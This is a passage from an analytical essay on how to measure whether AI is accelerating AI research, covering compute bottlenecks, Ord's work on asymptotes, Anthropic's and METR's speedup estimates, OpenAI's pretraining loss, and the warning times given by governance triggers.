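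A fixed weight may still be too optimistic, because it implies that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, considers a formula in which a shortage of chips limits progress however many researchers there are. With mild dependence between researchers and chips, Davidson finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If the dependence is much stronger, the ceiling in the same kind of formula can be as low as twofold. A 30-fold ceiling would eventually stop the acceleration, but it is far above the twofold and fivefold thresholds that companies have set.

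Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the strength of this dependence from data on AI companies. In their first model, researchers and computing power are good substitutes for each other, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. In their second, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Each input is then almost useless without the other, so adding researchers achieves little unless computing power grows in proportion. The data on computing power and wages were limited, but better data of that kind wouldn't show which model is right.

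History provides some evidence for the first model. Computing power per researcher has changed enormously, yet progress hasn't stalled for lack of computing power or researchers. But the largest training runs have grown too, so the number of full-scale experiments each researcher can run has changed much less, and this history is only weak evidence against the second model.

Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but this doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second model. As Chan, Winter and colleagues note, the same algorithms make the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a laboratory that uses the gain to train a bigger model needs as much compute as before for a full-scale experiment.

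*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025) reports University of Chicago research suggesting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. The finding favours the pessimistic model, but it is based on algorithms found by human researchers. A much larger number of AI researchers might learn more from small experiments, and no historical data can show whether they would.

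### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They propose three:

- Give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves the software.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones.
- Separate the gains from better data from the gains due to better algorithms, by controlling which of each goes into a training run.

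The first would measure the disputed weight most directly, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials of this kind. Halving a team's computing power should reduce its progress by about 29% if the weight is one half, and by about 37% if it is two thirds. That difference will be hard to detect because a single lucky discovery could make up most of a team's output for the year.

The second would show whether small experiments remain informative, but its most valuable tests are as expensive as the largest training runs. Only a few companies could afford them, and they have little reason to publish the results. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate.

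Companies could release some useful data without running any experiment. Chan, Winter and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would replace the guessed spending shares above. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also recommends reporting the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Together, these data would make *s*·*r* much easier to estimate, and they would be easy to collect. However, spending shares measure the contribution of computing power only if companies divide their money well.

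### Acceleration without an asymptote

Suppose these efforts show that *r* is 1.3. The growth model then predicts that software efficiency will have a vertical asymptote, a date by which it passes every finite level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this prediction depends on the form of the equation, and that progress can keep accelerating forever without an asymptote.

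His first argument keeps the usual picture of smooth, continuous feedback. If *f*(*A*) is the speed at which capability *A* improves, the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

*t** = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

There is an asymptote only if the doubling times have a finite sum. In the usual model, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by a fixed factor, say 1.2, so the doublings take 1 year, 10 months, 8.3 months and so on, which adds up to a finite total. If each doubling instead *adds* a fixed amount to the growth rate, growth is still faster than exponential, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Ord thinks this could happen if, for example, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew.

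In continuous models, this kind of growth occupies a narrow zone that any duplicated effort or shortage of ideas could push progress out of. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the generation time of the feedback loop. After any finite number of rounds, each with a finite improvement, capability is still finite. Ord proves that an asymptote therefore requires two things:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
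- Capability must grow without limit as the rounds continue.

For instance, if the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the previous one, all the rounds together take 24 months. The first condition holds, and a laboratory that gained only one index point per round would reach an asymptote. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, so the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Ten rounds take 35 months and a thousand rounds take 90, but the total has no upper limit. This laboratory will never reach an asymptote, even if every round brings a much larger improvement than the last.

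Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed generation time of six months, and its software becomes 2 times as efficient in the first cycle, 4 times in the second and 16 times in the third. Its average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5. If the pattern continues, the doubling time approaches zero, but the laboratory completes only two cycles a year, so its progress never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the toy example, doublings that take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on add up to infinite progress within eight months only if the laboratory can put improvements to use almost instantly once the doublings become very short.

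Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens generation times, settle at a much faster exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off.

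### What a finite record can show

Suppose a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In the standard model, where growth that doesn't slow down is either exponential or has a vertical asymptote, this would be the start of an explosion. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability follows roughly e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. Compounded monthly, it reaches about 310 times its starting level after a year. It continues to accelerate but is finite at every later date.

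More months of data wouldn't settle the question, because an asymptote depends on what happens in all later rounds. Two laboratories could have identical records for three years, and then one could reach its shortest possible cycle while the other keeps shortening its own. Slow progress now doesn't rule out an explosion either, since faster growth later can make up for it, provided progress never stops. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the analyst assumes a functional form, such as constant values of λ and β.

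He treats returns above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as limited evidence against it. He recommends also looking at how returns are changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Most published estimates of *r* are near the borderline, where small differences lead to very different futures, but measurements of AI capability are rough.

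The choice of scale affects the reproduction number for AI research, and it can also decide whether a growth trigger fires. Suppose an index reads 1, 4, 9 and 16 in four successive years. The yearly gains rise from 3 points to 5 and then 7, but on a logarithmic scale they fall from 2 doublings to 1.2 and then 0.8. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the rating is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

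Taking logarithms doesn't create or remove an asymptote, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. An asymptote is therefore less sensitive to the choice of scale than acceleration is, but a finite record can't establish that an asymptote exists.

Some measures can even reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system goes from failing once every 100 hours to once every 1,000 and then to never, its average time between failures becomes infinite. Ord gives a similar warning about METR's *time horizon*, which measures how long a task AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

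### Evidence of danger without proof of an explosion

A government could reply that it needs evidence of danger, not proof that progress will go to infinity. This is a good reply, and Ord would probably accept most of it, because he doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite progress and regards even a constant tenfold speedup as dangerous.

The presence of an asymptote can also be a poor guide to which laboratory is more dangerous. Suppose two laboratories both start with software that doubles once a year. At the first, every doubling adds 50% of the starting pace, so its growth has no asymptote. At the second, every doubling multiplies the pace by 1.2, so its growth has one.

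| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptote | never | after 5.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 4.8 years | 5.3 years |

The second laboratory doesn't get ahead until the 29th doubling, when software is more than 500 million times as efficient as at the start. If a dangerous capability is ten or twenty doublings away, the laboratory without an asymptote reaches it first, and a trigger that required evidence of an asymptote would not fire for that laboratory.

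Ord's theorem is therefore not a serious objection to a returns trigger, which requires only evidence that progress will keep accelerating through the next several doublings. But the trigger still needs a value of *r* for those doublings, and this reply doesn't improve the estimates. Returns can also change after they are measured and before the danger arrives. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a shortage of people, chips or data can weaken the feedback even after it has crossed the paper's threshold for becoming self-sustaining.

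The strength of evidence needed depends on the action it would trigger. Given the estimates above, a government could reasonably think *r* is as likely to be above 1 as below it. That is more than enough to justify asking companies for data. A rule that halts development once *r* probably exceeds 1 is much harder to defend, because the halt would depend on whether an official chose a weight of one half or two thirds for computing power.

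### Reporting generation times

Because generation time matters so much in his model, Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later phase when models learn from problems with checkable answers. The proposal's clear advantages are that laboratories know when their training runs start and finish, and that these dates don't depend on which capability scale an analyst prefers.

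OpenAI would already need similar records to apply its fivefold threshold, so reporting the figures to a government would add little work. The company might still object to revealing its schedule to competitors.

The main weakness is that many feedback loops have no clear generations. A laboratory may update one model every week, train another for three months and improve its research tools every day. If it could choose which cycle to report, it could make its generations look long or short. A useful rule would have to specify which events to record, such as the start and end of each large training run and the date researchers first used the resulting model in their work. The date of first use matters because a finished model adds nothing to the loop until researchers use it.

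Generation times also mean little without knowing how much each model improves. If a laboratory cuts its cycle from six months to three and each model gains 3 index points instead of 6, it still gains one point a month. Its speedup multiple hasn't changed, but a trigger based on generation time alone could be set off by the shorter cycle. The same trigger would miss an acceleration if the cycle stayed at six months but each model gained more than the last.

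The proposal is worth adopting as a reporting rule, provided that laboratories also report how much each generation improves on the last. The reports could show whether faster progress comes from shorter cycles or larger improvements per generation, and whether cycle length is approaching a minimum. They wouldn't reveal *r*. Data on how research spending is divided and results from experiments with randomised computing budgets would be more useful for estimating it.

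## How well can the speed of progress and its growth be measured?

The speedup multiple, *m*, should be easier to measure than returns to research, because it requires only a capability score, model dates and a baseline. The most thorough estimate for a single company puts Anthropic's *m* at about 2 in the autumn of 2026, though 1.3 and 3 are both plausible. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how fast *m* is growing, and the data so far don't clearly show whether it rose once and stayed there or is still rising. How much of the speedup AI caused is also in dispute.

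### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its test in April 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company first combines benchmark results into one number per model, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which it adapted from Epoch AI's public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both use item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to put test-takers and questions on one scale. In its basic form, a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability θ and the difficulty *b* of the task:

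P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit above it succeeds 73% of the time. Models don't have to take every test, so Anthropic could include about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

The method loses precision when the tests are too easy. A model four units above a task's difficulty succeeds 98% of the time and a model five units above succeeds 99%, so that extra unit of ability hardly changes the score. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left its AECI score with large error bars. Recent models also score too high on Anthropic's automated research tasks for the results to rule anything out.

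To measure speed, Anthropic plots each model's best configuration against time and drops any model that didn't beat its predecessors. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line before it and another after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio is a reading of *m* with the earlier segment as the baseline. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

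Almost all of that spread comes from the later slope. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The later line in the second case depends on two models released two months apart, one of which is the model with the large error bars, so the ratio of 4.3 is weak evidence that progress had quadrupled.

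Anthropic checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It remained most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score.

The slope ratio measures a level, although Anthropic describes it as a way to detect acceleration. Fitting a straight line after the breakpoint assumes a constant pace, which sets the growth of *m* after the break to zero. An analyst would need at least a third segment to estimate growth, and there were barely enough models for two.

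Anthropic mainly wants to use the test to rule out acceleration by AI. It argues that if general capabilities aren't accelerating, AI isn't accelerating them. That holds when progress is compared with past progress, but not when it is compared with what humans alone would achieve today.

### Why Anthropic did not count this as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold is for a doubling that AI causes, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. These interviews are the most direct evidence of what caused the gains. They are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check because the research is secret, although Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail.

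Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the slope can't show what Mythos Preview will add to its successors. This is a fair argument about Mythos Preview, but it weakens the test as a warning, because a model's contribution appears in the slope only after the company has built the next model.

Early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own didn't hold up well either. When Anthropic followed them up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what staff had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only positive claims. Checking only those claims would also miss any contributions that nobody had noticed.

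The remaining argument was that higher productivity doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. But the main basis for the decision was a judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than any of these four arguments. The officer judged from everyday use of the model inside the company that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

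### Why fourfold uplift can mean less than twofold progress

Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4x, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale.

Suppose a project takes 8 days of a researcher's work and 24 days of experiments. Fourfold uplift cuts the researcher's work to 2 days, so the project takes 26 days instead of 32 and is 1.23 times as fast. Even unlimited uplift would make the project only 1.33 times as fast.

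Real laboratories can speed up more than this, because researchers can work on other projects while experiments run and can use extra time to choose better experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take about 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. It didn't publish the speedup from the fourfold uplift it observed, but a power law gives a rough estimate. If the speed of progress varies as uplift to the power ε, and 40^ε = 2, then ε is about 0.19. Fourfold uplift then makes progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast.

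Other published figures imply different exponents:

| Basis for the exponent | ε | Speedup from fourfold uplift | Uplift needed for *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 40-fold estimate | 0.19 | 1.3 | 40 |
| Davidson and Houlden's values (λ = 0.6, labour weight one half) | 0.30 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Kwa's uplift of 2.8 and speedup of 1.8 | 0.57 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The same survey result could therefore mean that Anthropic was or was not past its threshold in April. This disagreement is largely the same as the one about computing power. If λ is 0.6 and labour has a weight of only one third, as Ho and Whitfill guess, ε is 0.2, almost exactly what Anthropic's estimate implies. A company that measures *m* through uplift must first settle much of the dispute about *r*.

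The survey was also an informal opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and Anthropic warned that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable. METR (2026) notes that participants in one of its own studies reported about a twofold uplift, and that both studies come with strong cautions. With a twofold uplift, Anthropic's implied exponent gives a speedup of just 1.14.

Uplift is thus an input to progress. Its one advantage over the slope ratio is that the cause is clear, because survey respondents were asked specifically about help from AI.

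### Later models

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, added a simpler comparison. Anthropic fitted a line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far above it the new models were. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above, which is within the usual error.

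Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier. This is reasonable for tracking a company's best model, but it means a release that falls back to the old trend can't lower the ratio. The ratio could fall only if time passed without a better model or if the successor to Mythos Preview was disappointing.

By the autumn there were more models to compare. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable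 ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmark success can overstate practical value. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests.

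*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise in *m* from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have brought *m* to about 1.7. The 80% is a guess, and outsiders can't examine it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

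*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's own public risk report of August gave a slightly lower figure, putting the speedup from AI below twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR derived a multiple of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful when the interval is as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, but it can determine whether a company reports that it has crossed a threshold.

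METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low. Anthropic's July policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and requires only that automation plausibly explain a doubling of that rate. On that reading, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the review, thinks the company has crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic's stock market filing says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

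### An earlier break with a different cause

AI progress had already sped up once, in 2024, before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

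Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against the following six months, added another observation and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than asking which curve best fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning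 works well.

Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. Progress is therefore about 2.3 times as fast, which is a speedup level of 2.3. The speedup seems to come from reasoning models and the training methods that came with them, rather than from AI doing research.

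Even the size and date of this break depend on the measure. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, though both presumably reflect the same event.

The growth of *m* is even harder to estimate from these results. With two straight lines, *m* jumps once in 2024 and then stays constant, so a growth trigger would fire only at the jump. But Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also performed well on individual measures, and under some of those curves *m* never stops growing. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

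Another explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that the company may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the industry's acceleration that year came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break in 2024 but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

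Epoch AI's public scores support the timing. Anthropic's scores rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. The recent pace is 3.7 times the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, so the choice of baseline affects the multiple more than statistical error does.

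METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, and its view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is consistent with both explanations. If late reasoning training caused the speedup, Anthropic's pace should settle at its new level, whereas if AI research assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. A good measurement of growth could therefore help identify the cause.

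dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's published points and found that they fit a third pattern, a one-time jump with the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A single larger model can produce such a jump without a lasting change in the pace of research. On this reading, some acceleration remains after the jump, but less than METR's headline figure.

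### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Capability indexes depend on benchmarks, which become too easy. Pretraining loss doesn't have this problem, because it measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first phase of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

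As a level, this multiple would exceed OpenAI's fivefold threshold if the company applied the threshold to loss. But the multiple is high partly because the baseline is slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of progress that a trigger based on loss would have missed.

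AI may not have caused the break in early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. In this account, falling behind also left OpenAI with spare computing power, which it could use to scale up several times in quick succession.

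To see roughly how much this could matter, suppose the loss fell at the slow rate for two years and at the fast rate for nine months. It would fall by about 0.16 over the 33 months, or 0.059 a year. That is 2.7 times the slow rate, while the fast rate alone is 7.1 times the slow rate. If gw is right, the lower figure is a better guide to how fast OpenAI's research was progressing.

The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI's test sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, the units that models predict. If it didn't correct for this, some of the early figures can't be compared with the later ones.

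Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool, but one with drawbacks as a basis for limits. The most obvious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

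The break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in the ECI or in METR's capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a government can't know whether the loss reveals a speedup that benchmarks miss or exaggerates one that is mostly catching up.

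The readings of level differ widely:

| Measure | Multiple | Suspected main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3 | Human research |
| AECI, METR, October 2026 | 1.9 | AI, tentatively |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 | Not clear |
| ECI, reasoning against non-reasoning models | 2.3 | Reasoning models |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 | Disputed |

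If a rule names only a number, such as 2 or 5, whether it triggers could depend on who chooses the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Agent workdays and research judgement

Companies have more precise records of how much they use AI than of how much faster it makes them. For example, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures effort, and an agent can spend a day on an experiment from which nobody learns anything.

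If each agent-workday were as useful as a human one, total research labour would be 4.1 times human labour alone. With the exponents in the uplift table, that would give an *m* of 1.3 to 2.2. The true effect is probably smaller, because high-level planning is a minimal share of what researchers delegate, and many of the longer tasks still need human help.

Use is also very uneven. In mid-August the median researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Total agent effort could therefore double because a few heavy users doubled theirs, with little change for most research projects. OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. AI clearly caused the increase in agent work, but these figures all measure inputs, so they don't show how much faster research became.

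A direct test of research judgement would come closer to measuring what AI contributes. For example, a laboratory could let its models choose the experiments and measure how much they learn from a given amount of computing power. It might find, say, that this efficiency doubles every three months.

That would be a very fast growth rate, but of an ability rather than of *m*. Doublings would add little while the staff still chose experiments better than the models did, but later doublings could add a great deal. If experimental computing power has a weight of one half, and AI chose every experiment, each doubling of efficiency could raise the pace of research by up to 41%. But OpenAI reported in September that people still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

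Such a test also couldn't show whether the models' judgement improved because AI helped to build them or because human researchers found better ways to train them. The doubling time would be most useful as an early indicator of what AI could contribute to research if a company let it.

### Why growth is noisier than level

An analyst measures speed by comparing two scores and the change in speed by comparing two speeds, and each comparison adds error. Suppose a company's best model has capability scores *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ at three dates half a year apart, each with an independent standard error of 2 points. Epoch AI's published 90% confidence intervals for the leading models of 2026 extend about 3 points on either side, which corresponds to a standard error of a little under 2.

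| Quantity | Formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope over half a year | (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / 0.5 | 2 × √2 / 0.5 = 5.7 points a year |
| Change between the two slopes | (*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁) / 0.5 | 2 × √6 / 0.5 = 9.8 points a year |

An error in the middle score has the largest effect because both slopes use that score. If it is 2 points too high, the first slope is 4 points a year too high and the second is 4 too low, so the change in slope comes out 8 points a year too low.

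If the true pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, the change of 14 is only 1.4 times its standard error. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the doubling about 30% of the time, and about one time in thirteen the estimated pace would fall. The higher level is easier to detect, because a pace of 28 is 2.5 standard errors above the baseline of 14 if the analyst already knows that baseline well.

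The difference is just as large for false alarms. If the true pace stays at 14, there is a less than 1% chance that half a year of data puts *m* above 2, but about a one-in-six chance that the second half-year looks at least twice as fast as the first.

Measuring more often in this way increases the error in the change of slope, to nearly 20 points a year when scores are three months apart. At *m* = 2 and a pace of 28, a growth trigger of 25% a quarter has to detect a rise of only 7 points a year, so it would fire in more than a third of quarters in which the true pace hadn't changed.

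The calculation may overstate the effect of scoring errors. Epoch AI scores successive models on many of the same benchmarks, so some errors affect the models equally and cancel in the difference between their scores. But the calculation leaves out noise in the timing of releases. With scores rising 28 points a year, a one-month delay in releasing a model shifts its position relative to the trend by 2.3 points, which is more than the assumed scoring error.

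In Epoch AI's series, whether progress appears to be speeding up depends on which models are compared. The series rises by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), which implies a steady pace. But it rises by 9.5 points a year from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and by 18.2 from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5, which implies that the pace nearly doubled. All five models were the best available when they came out. Fitting a line to every model is better than joining two points, but the analyst still has to choose where to put the break between the earlier and later trends.

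Forecasts based on METR's result have to assume a growth rate, because METR measured only one change in level. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also extrapolates to fully self-improving AI in less than a year. These forecasts could be right, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a doubling since October 2025 is equally consistent with a speedup that stays at 2x.

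Companies could reduce the noise by scoring their internal models every month, including partly trained ones. Thirteen monthly scores over the same year, each with an independent error of 2 points, would cut the error in the change of slope from 9.8 to about 7, so the doubling from 14 to 28 would be 2 standard errors. The benefit would be smaller if the monthly scores shared errors, as scores from partly trained versions of one model probably would. Without monthly scores, an analyst could get the same precision by spacing the three readings more than eight months apart, but the answer would take nearly a year and a half.

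## How much warning would each trigger give?

If the speedup multiple doubles every two years, an alarm set at twice the baseline pace goes off fourteen months before the pace reaches three times the baseline. If the multiple doubles every six months, the same alarm gives three and a half months' warning. Slow measurement can use up most of that time in either case. The warning time therefore depends as much on how the multiple rises as on where the threshold is, and some kinds of rise leave almost no time under any rule based on speed.

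### Davidson's two warnings

Davidson sets the danger level at software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every twelve months in that period, AI that made it halve every four months would reach that level. He expects this to require AI that can automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks. A year at that pace would make training eight times as efficient. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without extra computing power, but starting from a far more capable system.

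The first of his two warnings applies when software progress runs at twice the normal pace. It requires three years' worth of progress within 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. The window is long so that a lucky streak is less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. He wants labs to measure the pace every two months.

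Both versions use an average, which lags behind a rising multiple. The table shows how much warning each version gives before the multiple reaches 3, if the multiple grows steadily from 1.

| Multiple doubles every | Exact reading of 2 | Six-month rule | 18-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 14 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month late |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 3 weeks | 4 months late |

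The 18-month rule works only for slow accelerations. Davidson recognises that a very sudden rise would leave little time between twofold and threefold progress, and his second warning, a test of what AI can do, is meant for that case. A laboratory might try a new model on ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them unaided won't speed up progress much. The test only has to be so easy that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass, so it doesn't have to predict the size of the speedup.

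A company whose model passes would pause, unless it already had strong protective measures. If it doubted that the model would really speed up research, it could give a few employees access and run a randomised trial. If it then went ahead, it would review the decision every month for six months.

A task test can give earlier warning than a measurement of speed because a company can run it before its researchers start using the model. Speedup can be measured only once the model is already speeding up research. But it is hard to decide how difficult the test should be. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. A test for full automation would also miss that earlier acceleration. An easy test would catch it but would soon stop being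 informative, as Anthropic's automated research tasks already have.

Davidson's multiple also covers software alone, while Anthropic's covers AI progress as a whole. Cotra estimates that for software to double the pace of overall progress, it must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. METR's reading of about 2 for Anthropic would then put the company near Davidson's danger level, not his warning level. This comparison is rough, because the baselines differ and AI may not have caused the whole speedup. Still, a company that applied his twofold warning level to overall progress could get the warning only at about the time it reached the danger level.

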